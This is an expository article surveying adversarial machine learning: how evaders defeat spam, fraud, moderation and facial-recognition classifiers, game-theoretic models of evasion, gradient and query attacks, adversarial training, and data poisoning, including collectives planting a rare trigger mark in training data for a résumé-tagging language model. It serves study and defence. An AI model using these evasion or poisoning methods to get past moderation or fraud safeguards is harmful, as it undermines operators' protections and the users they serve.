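# Adversarial Inputs and Deliberate Noise Against Machine-Learning Classifiers, and How Platforms Respond

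## What these classifiers do and how people try to defeat them

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to assign an input to a class, such as "spam" or "not spam". Social platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, payment companies use them to block payments made with stolen cards, and police forces use them to identify wanted people in crowds. The operator is the platform, bank, employer or authority that runs the classifier and acts on its output. An evader is anyone who changes an input, or their own behaviour, to get a different output, whatever the motive.

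Researchers call the study of such contests adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool a model.

### From an input to an action

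Software first turns a post, a payment or a face into features, which are measurable properties written as numbers. A trained model combines the features into a score. The operator sets a threshold, the score above which it acts, and chooses the action.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how Facebook checks posts. One model predicts from the wording or the picture whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer, and the reviewers' decisions become training data. Meta is now phasing in more advanced AI systems, which according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) cope better with slang, emoji and regional code words. A large language model that sorts posts into "violating" and "not violating" is still a classifier.

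Payment screening works in much the same way, but faster. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, evaluates hundreds of risk factors for each payment, according to Stripe's *Risk insights*. The software compares these factors with patterns from past honest and fraudulent payments and gives some more weight than others. In Stripe's *Fraud scores explained*, for example, a location mismatch counts for more than a minor irregularity. The result is a single score, which the business uses to approve, block or review the payment. Businesses can also change the blocking threshold, according to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*.

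Live facial recognition checks whether passers-by are on a watchlist. The software converts each face to a string of numbers and scores how close they are to the numbers for a photograph on the list. London's Metropolitan Police publishes the results of every deployment. For the deployment in Croydon on 9 January 2026, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records a watchlist of 17,909 people, a score threshold of 0.64 and an estimated 7,720 faces. The system raised nine alerts. Officers confirmed eight as true and one as false, and made six arrests.

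### The threshold and its two errors

A false positive is an innocent input that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a violating input that it misses. Meta illustrates both with three pictures. The first shows a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar across the top, and the third has two small word changes that make the headline true. A system that acts on loose matches will remove the true headline along with the misleading one, while a system that requires a closer match will miss the screenshot.

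Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Stripe gave rough figures for this tradeoff for businesses that issue cards, on a page it has since marked as deprecated. Its tools caught 25–30% of fraud by transaction volume when tuned to prevent fraud, and 10–15% of the charges they flagged were fraudulent. When tuned to approve as many payments as possible, they caught only 10–15% of fraud, but 25–30% of flagged charges were fraudulent, so most flagged charges were legitimate at either setting.

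When violations are rare, even a low rate of false flags can make most flags wrong. Suppose people upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 violating posts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right. In general, if a share *p* of inputs breaks the rules, and the classifier catches a share *r* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are right is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

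Now suppose that evasion cuts the catch rate to 50%. The operator can lower the threshold until the classifier again catches 90%, but more innocent posts now score above the line. If the rate of wrong flags rises to 3%, the numbers look like this:

| | Violating posts caught | Violating posts missed | Innocent posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
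| Evasion, same threshold | 500 | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| Evasion, lower threshold | 900 | 100 | 29,970 | 2.9% |

The operator has recovered 400 violating posts by flagging 19,980 more innocent ones, about 50 for each post recovered. Ordinary users bear the harm of these wrong flags unless the operator pays reviewers to check them first. The 3% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on how much the scores of innocent and violating posts overlap. An operator can also retrain the classifier or look at other signals. But flagging more posts to recover the missed ones does catch more innocent posts, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) lists adversarial attacks among the events that can temporarily increase wrongful removals.

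Violating posts are about as rare in the example as they are on a real platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. But the example's error rate is much too high for a large platform's removals. Meta estimates that about 91% of its removals on Facebook were correct. To match that while catching 90% of the same 1,000 violating posts, a classifier could wrongly flag only about 89 innocent posts, or one in 11,000. Meta's *Precision* (2025) shows that the estimate also reflects the work of human reviewers, so it does not describe a classifier's raw output.

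A small error rate can still mean millions of mistakes. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that less than 0.1% of all content was removed by mistake in the same quarter. These figures can both be true because the percentage is calculated over hundreds of billions of posts.

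Facial recognition shows the effect of rarity more clearly. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, or roughly one in 250,000. The British Transport Police had a similar rate, with one false alert among over 330,000 faces scanned at London stations. But Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that they got no correct alerts, so every alert was wrong. In the Metropolitan Police's deployments, nearly every alert is right. Much of that difference could come from how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras.

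Errors may also fall unevenly across ethnic groups. Eight of ten false alerts in an earlier London tally involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police force responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

### Altering one input, or adding noise to a record

An evader can alter a single input so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still reads it as before. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation. NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example more loosely, as a modified input that makes a deployed model misbehave. The stricter definition matters in practice because the evader usually needs people to understand the input the same way. For example, a threat must still read as a threat to its recipient,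 and a fake bank page must still look like the bank's. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of initially flagged inputs that are no longer flagged after alteration.

Obfuscation adds false or misleading behaviour to a person's record so that their true behaviour is hard to infer. Someone who does not want an advertising company to learn their interests might run searches on subjects they care nothing about. The real searches stay in the record, and none of them has to fool a classifier on its own. Obfuscation can succeed partially, depending on how much less the operator can infer, whereas an altered post either gets through or does not. Evidence that one strategy works is of little use in judging the other. NIST's taxonomy has no separate heading for obfuscation.

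Evasion and obfuscation both differ from poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training examples or training process. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack during training and evasion as an attack once the model is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) had already made a similar distinction, and one of its cases shows how noise can become poisoning. A detector learned the normal pattern of traffic on a computer network in order to spot floods of malicious traffic. An attacker who sent extra traffic, or "chaff", along one route during training taught the detector to treat large swings on that route as normal, so it tended to miss the real flood. Raising the chaff gradually took longer but was harder to notice. False behaviour is therefore obfuscation if the operator only analyses the record and poisoning if the operator also trains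 on it, and the person producing the noise may not know which is happening.

Other people bypass the classifier, for example by taking over an account with a good history or moving the conversation somewhere the operator does not scan. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, which is a reasonable way to organise a textbook but doesn't reflect what evaders do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, stress that a model is one component of a larger system; Facebook's spam defence, for instance, has several layers in front of its content classifiers. They also describe an attack on the step that prepares an image for the model, so that the model received a different image and correctly labelled that one.

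Some cases don't fit neatly into these categories. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to use masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people to fool the checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. Vassilev and colleagues classify these as evasion, but holding up another person's photograph involves no perturbation, and a human looking at the same image might well make the same mistake. The usual defence is a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photo, a mask or an injected video.

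### What an evader can know

In a white-box attack, the evader knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which small change will move the score furthest. Hardly any real evader knows this much. Researchers study white-box attacks because they are the worst case, so a defence that withstands them should withstand weaker attacks too.

A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Each query, meaning an input submitted to see the output, reveals a little about the model. Some services return a score, which shows the attacker whether a change helped, while others return only the verdict. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also avoid querying the target by building a substitute model and finding inputs that fool it, in the hope that they will also fool the target, which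 is called transfer. In a "gray-box" attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its design but not its parameters.

Many real evaders have less than this. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when the people subject to it may not learn whether anything happened, when, or why. A post that reaches few readers may have triggered a classifier, or it may simply not have interested people. The same input can also produce different responses at different times. Laboratory attacks that rely on promptly seeing the true output for every query are hard to apply to such a system, and its users have to guess what it does. Algospeak, the substitute words and spellings that users adopt because they expect automated moderation, comes from this guessing, and its existence does not prove that a classifier ever targeted the original word.

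The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the operator trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, which also harms ordinary users. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Testing a defence only against old attacks doesn't show that it can resist adaptive ones, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

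### Who evades, and how anyone would know

Evaders include spammers and fraudsters, but also protesters who cover their faces, privacy advocates, and teenagers who want to get past an age check. Some break no rule, such as a person who respells a word because a classifier keeps removing their harmless post. All of these people can use the same technique, but the consequences of failure differ, and game-theoretic models treat that difference formally. A spammer with a thousand accounts can lose most of them and carry on, while a wanted man walking past a police camera has only one chance to avoid recognition.

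The evidence comes from theory, laboratory experiments and tests of live services, each with its own limits. Theory can show what follows from assumptions about costs and knowledge, but not whether those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments measure success rates precisely because the researcher knows the true class of every input, but they cover a narrow range of systems. Of 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images, and 20% experimented on real systems. Tests of live services do examine real systems, but their results may no longer apply once the operator updates the service.

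Evidence of what people do outside experiments comes from posts and web pages collected in the field, court records, and surveys. Field collections contain only evasion that somebody recognised, and court records cover only people whom investigators caught. Surveys can reach people who were never caught, but respondents often cannot tell whether their trick worked or was unnecessary. Operators hold the best data, but they choose what to publish and cannot count the cases they missed. For example, the Metropolitan Police table has columns for true and false alerts but none for wanted people who walked past unrecognised.

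## Theory: what evasion costs each side

Evading a classifier usually has drawbacks for the evader. A spammer who rewords an advertisement to get it past a filter may end up with a worse advertisement, and a fraudster who replaces one large payment with many small ones has more work to do for the same money. Theorists start from these drawbacks to work out when evasion is still worthwhile, and what burden stopping it places on the operator and ordinary users.

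### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) models spam filtering as a game between an operator and a spammer. The operator gains utility from each correct verdict and loses utility from each wrong one, and blocking a legitimate message can count as a much bigger loss than missing a spam. Measuring some features also reduces the operator's utility. The spammer's utility for a message is *U* − *W*(*x*, *x*′), where *U* is the value of getting the message delivered and *W*(*x*, *x*′) is the utility lost by changing the original message *x* into *x*′. So the spammer alters a message only if the value of delivery exceeds the loss from altering it.

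The filter was naive Bayes, the standard method for spam at the time. It gives each word a weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer's best response is to make the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold, if those changes cost less than delivery is worth. Suppose delivery is worth 20, each added word costs 1, and the most innocent-looking words each subtract 2 from the total. A message 6 above the threshold needs three added words, so the spammer adds them. A message 50 above the threshold would need 25 words, which cost more than delivery is worth, so the spammer sends it unchanged.

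The operator can do the same calculation and adjust the filter. For each incoming message, the adjusted filter works out which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into it, and counts their probabilities towards the message being spam. It also treats a message as less likely to be spam if the spammer would have disguised it before sending, so some legitimate messages that look like undisguised spam can pass.

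Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could either add up to 20 words or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. These results are for an operator who counts a blocked legitimate message as ten times worse than a missed spam:

| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
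| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Swaps synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Swaps synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Added words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adjusted filter reduced missed spam to its level before any evasion, without blocking more legitimate mail. That is much better than lowering the threshold, but it relies on very generous assumptions. The model assumes that each player knows the other's costs and utilities, that the spammer knows every weight in the filter, and that the operator knows the spammer is planning against the old filter. Dalvi and colleagues accept that players are unlikely to know all this in practice, but think each could make a rough guess.

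Over many rounds of the game with added words, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Spammers adopted the most innocent-looking words, which made those words look like spam. When spammers dropped the words, the words looked innocent again, and the cycle repeated.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio looked for a stable outcome in a related game where both sides can adapt fully. They found that the defender has to choose at random between several thresholds, since an attacker can exploit any fixed rule. The attacker's best plan is to imitate normal behaviour, but only the kinds that bring the most reward.

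### Finding a cheap evasion by trial and error

A real spammer can't read the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore gave their spammer much less: one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and the ability to send test messages and see the verdicts. The spammer does know which features the filter might use and what each change would cost. The cost of a message *x* is

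*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ*|,

where *x** is the message the spammer would ideally send, and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would cost more than removing most other words. The spammer is not trying to reconstruct the filter, only to find a message that passes at close to the lowest possible cost.

Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. They proved that if the features can take any numerical value, a spammer can evade the classifier at a cost as close to the minimum as they like, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Some single feature moves the score furthest per unit of cost, so the spammer only needs to find that feature and change it.

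If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word appears, and every change has the same cost, the spammer can always find a way past the filter for at most twice the lowest possible cost. The spammer can do this without understanding the filter. This is surprising because Lowd and Meek also proved that working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

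They then trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, and set each to flag 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could change only words from a list, either 23,000 dictionary words or one of two sets of 1,000. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not begin because no exchange of words between the two starting messages changed the filter's verdict. In the other runs, the spammer succeeded by changing a median of 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the list, and never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number needed.

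However, the spammer needed many queries, with a median of about 9,000 to 25,000 using the short lists and 119,000 to 261,000 using the dictionary. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of the subject would cut these numbers a lot. The recent attacks that Vassilev and colleagues survey, many of which use gradients or estimates of them, need far fewer. The cost function doesn't count queries, which is reasonable for a spammer with a free test account but wrong for someone who loses their account after a handful of removed posts. Even a few hundred queries may be too many for that person.

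### Raising the bar

Spammers are not the only people who respond to a classifier. Students whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a university might want to use the number of books in predicting which applicants will succeed. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, used this example to introduce a general model. The operator publishes a classifier *f*. A person with features *x* then moves to whichever *x*′ maximises

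*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

where *f*(*x*′) is the value of the verdict and *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of the move. The operator wants its verdicts to be right about the person's original features, and chooses *f* knowing how people will respond.

Suppose a website gives each account a trust score from 0 to 1 and lets accounts with at least 0.5 post links. Being allowed to post links is worth 1 to each user, and faking a higher score costs 5 per unit. Faking is worthwhile only if it costs at most 1, so evaders will raise their scores by at most 0.2, which is enough for those who start between 0.3 and 0.5 to pass. If the site raises the threshold to 0.7, faking is no longer worthwhile for anyone who starts below 0.5. But the site now also refuses honest users who score between 0.5 and 0.7, unless they fake too.

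To put numbers on this, spread 1,000 users evenly over the scores, and suppose that everyone who starts at 0.5 or above is honest and everyone else is an evader:

| Bar | Evaders who get in | Honest users below the bar | Cost of reaching the bar, averaged over all honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 200 | 0.20 |

If honest users fake whenever it is worth it to them, a bar of 0.7 admits all 500 of them and no evaders, although 200 of the honest users have to fake to get the admission they already deserved. If honest users never fake, the site makes 200 mistakes at every bar in the table, because each evader that a higher bar keeps out is matched by an honest user it also keeps out.

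Hardt and colleagues proved that a bar of this kind is close to the best an operator can do when costs are "separable". The cost of a move is then the price of the new position minus the value of the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. Buying extra books has a cost of this kind. With separable costs, the operator can efficiently find a near-optimal bar from labelled examples.

With more general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that finding even a locally optimal one is also computationally hard. This considerably limits the positive result for separable costs, because *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) describes separability as a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement.

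Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places, half of them spam. They set costs according to what a spammer would lose, so removing a link had a high cost, because the link is often the purpose of the message, and making the message longer had a very low one. They then deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs. It still beat a standard classifier, even when spammers did only a little gaming. A blend of the two classifiers often did well both with and without gaming. The reviews were real, but the researchers simulated the gaming by calculating how spammers would respond under a cost function the researchers had written themselves.

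### Who pays for a higher bar

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measured the cost to people who deserve to pass, which earlier work had left out. Their "social burden", shown in the last column of the table above, is the lowest cost of passing, averaged over those people. They assumed that moving to a position where people are more likely to deserve to pass always costs more, and that moving to one where they are less likely to deserve it costs nothing. Under those conditions, any classifier that is more accurate against strategic users than the ordinary one also imposes a higher burden.

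The most accurate bar is the highest one that a person at 0.5 can still reach, which is 0.7 in the example. It also imposes the highest burden of any bar an operator would sensibly choose. Milli and colleagues argue that operators should often choose an intermediate bar. In the example, a bar of 0.6 keeps out half of the evaders with a quarter of the burden. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets an operator control this tradeoff.

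The burden can also fall unevenly. If one group needs *κ* times as much money or effort as another to change its features, and deserving members of both start from the same positions, the gap between their burdens is (*κ* − 1) times the other group's burden. The gap therefore grows as the threshold for acceptance rises. Milli and colleagues give the example of a company looking for influencers, where rich people can buy followers and everyone else has to attract them.

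A gap also appears if deserving members of one group start with lower scores. In a set of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A lender that raised its threshold to guard against gaming would widen the gap. The scores are real, but the researchers had to assume the cost of raising one.

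Costs may also differ between evaders and honest users. Someone who fakes accounts for a living probably pays less per account than an ordinary user. If each unit of score costs honest users 10 instead of 5, they can raise their scores by only 0.1. At a bar of 0.7, the 100 honest users between 0.5 and 0.6 are then shut out even if they are willing to fake.

### Changing the classifier together

The evaders in these models treat the classifier as fixed and change only their own inputs. One person's data makes almost no difference to a model trained on millions of records, but a group can change what the model learns. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied groups such as gig workers who agree to alter their data in the same way. The technique resembles poisoning, though they describe it as people legitimately pursuing their own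 interests.

In their main case, the members add a rare mark to their data and attach a label they want, such as "high quality". They succeed if the trained model gives that label to anything that carries the mark. Let *α* be the group's share of the data, and let *ξ* be the largest share of ordinary data that already carries the mark. Let *Δ* measure how strongly the ordinary data favours some other label for marked inputs, up to a maximum of 1. If the operator trains the best possible classifier on the combined data, the success rate *S* satisfies

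*S* ≥ 1 − *Δξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*.

The group only has to outweigh the ordinary examples that carry the same mark, and there are few of these if the mark is rare. Rearranging the formula shows that a share of *Δξ*/(1 − *S* + *Δξ*) of the data is enough for a success rate of *S*. If one ordinary input in 1,000 has the mark and *Δ* is 1, a group with about 1% of the data is guaranteed a 90% success rate. If only one in 100,000 has it, 0.01% is enough.

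The theory matched experiments on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, in which a language model learned to tag each résumé with IT skills. When the group could change both the text and the skill labels, it gained consistent control by changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to change about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, it could not reliably make that skill the model's top prediction.

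The weaker version is probably closer to what users of a moderated platform could do, because reviewers supply many of the training labels there. The researchers also trained the model themselves, and their model of the firm does not include a search for suspicious marks.

The group also has to persuade people to join. Suppose taking part has a cost *c*, and people who stay out still get a fraction *γ* of the benefit. Hardt and colleagues show that joining is worthwhile only if the success rate *S* is greater than *c*/(1 − *γ*). With *c* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.5, the success rate must exceed 20% before anyone has a selfish reason to join. With *γ* at 0.95, it would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible. A planted mark may well be close to the second case, because it works for anyone who knows about it, whether or not they helped to plant it.

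Later papers model the groups more realistically. *Sync or Sink* (2025) deals with members who carry out the plan imperfectly, so a group's success depends on its coordination as well as its size. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers groups with different aims acting on the same system, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) analyses how the outcome depends on their sizes and how well their aims agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) treats the same problem statistically.

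One result in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines operators who train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. This should make it harder for a small group to influence the model, since its power comes from its members' records. *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites research on how such tactics could get lesser-known musicians heard on streaming services and raise prices on ride-hailing platforms.

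### Known costs, rational evaders and visible verdicts

Operators rarely know what evasion costs, and a wrong guess can be harmful. Suppose the website has raised its bar from 0.5 to 0.7, and a new tool then halves the cost of faking, from 5 to 2.5 per unit. Evaders can now gain 0.4, so those who start above 0.3 get in. These are the same 200 evaders who got in when the bar was at 0.5, but the 200 honest users below the new bar still have to pay or stay out.

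Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, consider it unrealistic in security to assume that both sides know each other's costs and aims. Instead, their operator describes its uncertainty about the evader as a range of possible costs and beliefs, then simulates many evaders from that range to estimate how likely each alteration is. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the operator starts without knowing people's costs and improves its classifier over many rounds by watching how they respond. Both approaches are more believable than assuming perfect knowledge, but the second would still struggle if costs changed faster than the operator could learn them.

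Milli and colleagues also doubt that real users find their best response. They mention romance authors who learned to game Amazon's book recommendations by swapping information in private chat groups. Since such knowledge spreads slowly, they suggest that an operator could raise its bar gradually. Setting the bar for perfectly rational evaders on the first day would burden honest users to stop evasion that hardly anyone has learned yet.

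Evaders can also benefit from attacks that are caught. In the model by Dritsoula and colleagues, attackers keep the reward from a detected attack and lose only the chance of future rewards. This fits a malicious app that earns money for weeks before the app store removes it. For such an attacker, an evasion that takes little effort and works briefly can be better than a lasting one that takes much more.

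The assumption that evaders can see a classifier's verdicts matters most for those who learn by trial and error. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often learn how it works from its verdicts. Lowd and Meek's spammer learned this way, but only because every test message got a clear and prompt answer. The "invisible" systems described by Apruzzese and colleagues do not give such answers. Lowd and Meek left open how well their approach would work against a filter that gives noisy answers or that the operator keeps retraining.

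Hiding the rule also hurts honest users. Someone who scores 0.6 but doesn't know the cutoff can't tell whether they pass, and may spend resources raising a score that was already high enough.

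## Laboratory experiments on image and text classifiers

In the models above, people evade a classifier only when they gain more from the new verdict than they lose by making the change. With images, they can lose almost nothing. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They found a barely visible change that worked for every picture they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every picture in one set of altered photographs "ostrich".

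This was surprising because networks handle ordinary noise fairly well. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Calculated changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Suppose an evader can change each input by at most *ε*. To raise the score as much as possible, the evader raises every input that has a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every input that has a negative weight by *ε*. The score then rises by

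*ε* Σ |*w*ᵢ| = *εmn*,

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the mean absolute weight.

A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image has 10,000 inputs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and *ε* is 0.1, each pixel shifts the score by only 0.001 on average, but together they shift it by 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If the weights are all equally large, they would typically shift the score by about 0.1, a hundredth of the shift the evader gets by choosing the sign of each change.

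Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because designers choose components that make them easy to train. That suggested a quick attack. The gradient shows whether brightening each pixel would increase or decrease the network's error, and the attack moves every pixel in the harmful direction at once, by the same small amount, *ε*. With *ε* at 0.25, one digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. An *ε* of 0.007 was enough to change a much larger network's classification of a photograph.

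Linearity is probably only part of the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each input. The linearity argument is still exact for linear classifiers, and the attack does work on networks.

### Gradients, transfer and repeated queries

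An evader with full access to a model can use its gradient to alter an image. The standard laboratory attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps instead of one. It recalculates the gradient after each step and, whenever the total change exceeds the limit, brings the image back within it.

Without that access, the evader can build inputs that fool a substitute model and rely on transfer, meaning that the same inputs also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition networks of different sizes. Images built to fool the larger network made the smaller one err 20.3% of the time, and images built to fool the smaller network made the larger one err 6.6% of the time. Random noise fooled neither network, even when it was stronger than the changes in those images. Goodfellow and colleagues think transfer happens because models trained on the same task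 learn similar weights, so similar changes fool them.

Transfer attacks require no queries to the target, but Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that their success is limited because the evader hasn't tailored the change to the target. Even so, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled current commercial models with transfer methods known for a decade.

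The third route is to query the target itself. This works even if the service returns only a verdict, because the verdict flips somewhere between a flagged image and a permitted one. A query attack finds such points and searches for ones closer and closer to the flagged image. The original version needed more than 100,000 queries to do this reliably. Later versions needed between ten and a thousand times fewer.

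### Words cannot change by a small amount

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can't make a similarly small change to a word. Language models convert words to numbers, so an attacker can calculate a gradient for them, but nudging those numbers a little usually gives a result that corresponds to no word. The attacker has to replace whole words or characters instead, and readers can see every replacement. In a presentation on adversarial training, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues give the example of replacing "movie" with "film" in a film review, which could change whether a classifier labels the review positive.

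The linear argument is much weaker for text. Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 yes-or-no word features, each with a weight of 0.01 or -0.01. Adding or removing a word shifts the score by 0.01, so a shift of 10 takes 1,000 edits, which would leave little of the original message. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed far fewer edits because real filters give some words much larger weights.

Attacks on text classifiers also require a different kind of search. A 20-word message with five possible substitutes for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or almost four quadrillion. No attacker can try them all, so attacks usually combine single substitutions that lower the classifier's score.

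Researchers can limit how much an image changes by setting *ε*, but no numerical limit ensures that an altered sentence keeps its meaning. Replacing "movie" with "film" in a review is safe, but other near-synonyms change the tone or the claim. An attack success rate for text is therefore of little use unless people have checked that the altered messages still serve their purpose.

### Training on adversarial examples

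In an early test of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on altered and unaltered digits, weighted equally, and kept generating new alterations against the current version of the network. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

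That network had only learned to resist a one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the general goal as

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

*θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* is an input with correct label *y*, and *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by at most *ε*. The inner part finds the change to each input that increases the loss most, and the outer part chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss under those changes. As in the spam game, the operator prepares for the evader's best response, but here the evader faces a fixed limit on the change instead of a cost for making it.

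Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. A poor approximation would leave the network open to better attacks. To test theirs, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the results were all about equally damaging. They concluded that a network that resists this attack should resist any other that uses only gradients.

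They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 46% of the photographs correctly under the strongest attack and 64% under transfer attacks. The networks had to be much larger than ones trained only to classify ordinary images.

The protection covers only the changes in *S*. A network trained to resist small shifts in every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to attack the model continually while training it. According to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), most real-world image classification did not use adversarial training because it affected accuracy and training time and was harder to implement. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most applications may not need robust models yet, since other design choices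 could remove the risk.

### How adaptive attacks overturned published defences

Researchers proposed many alternatives to adversarial training, and a lot of them seemed to work better. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, all of them presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless to an attacker, so the usual attack couldn't find the adversarial examples that still existed.

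Some defences added a processing step that had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real step to get the model's output, but used a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. When a defence altered the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Defences with very long chains of calculation produced gradients that vanished or exploded, and they avoided this by restating the problem.

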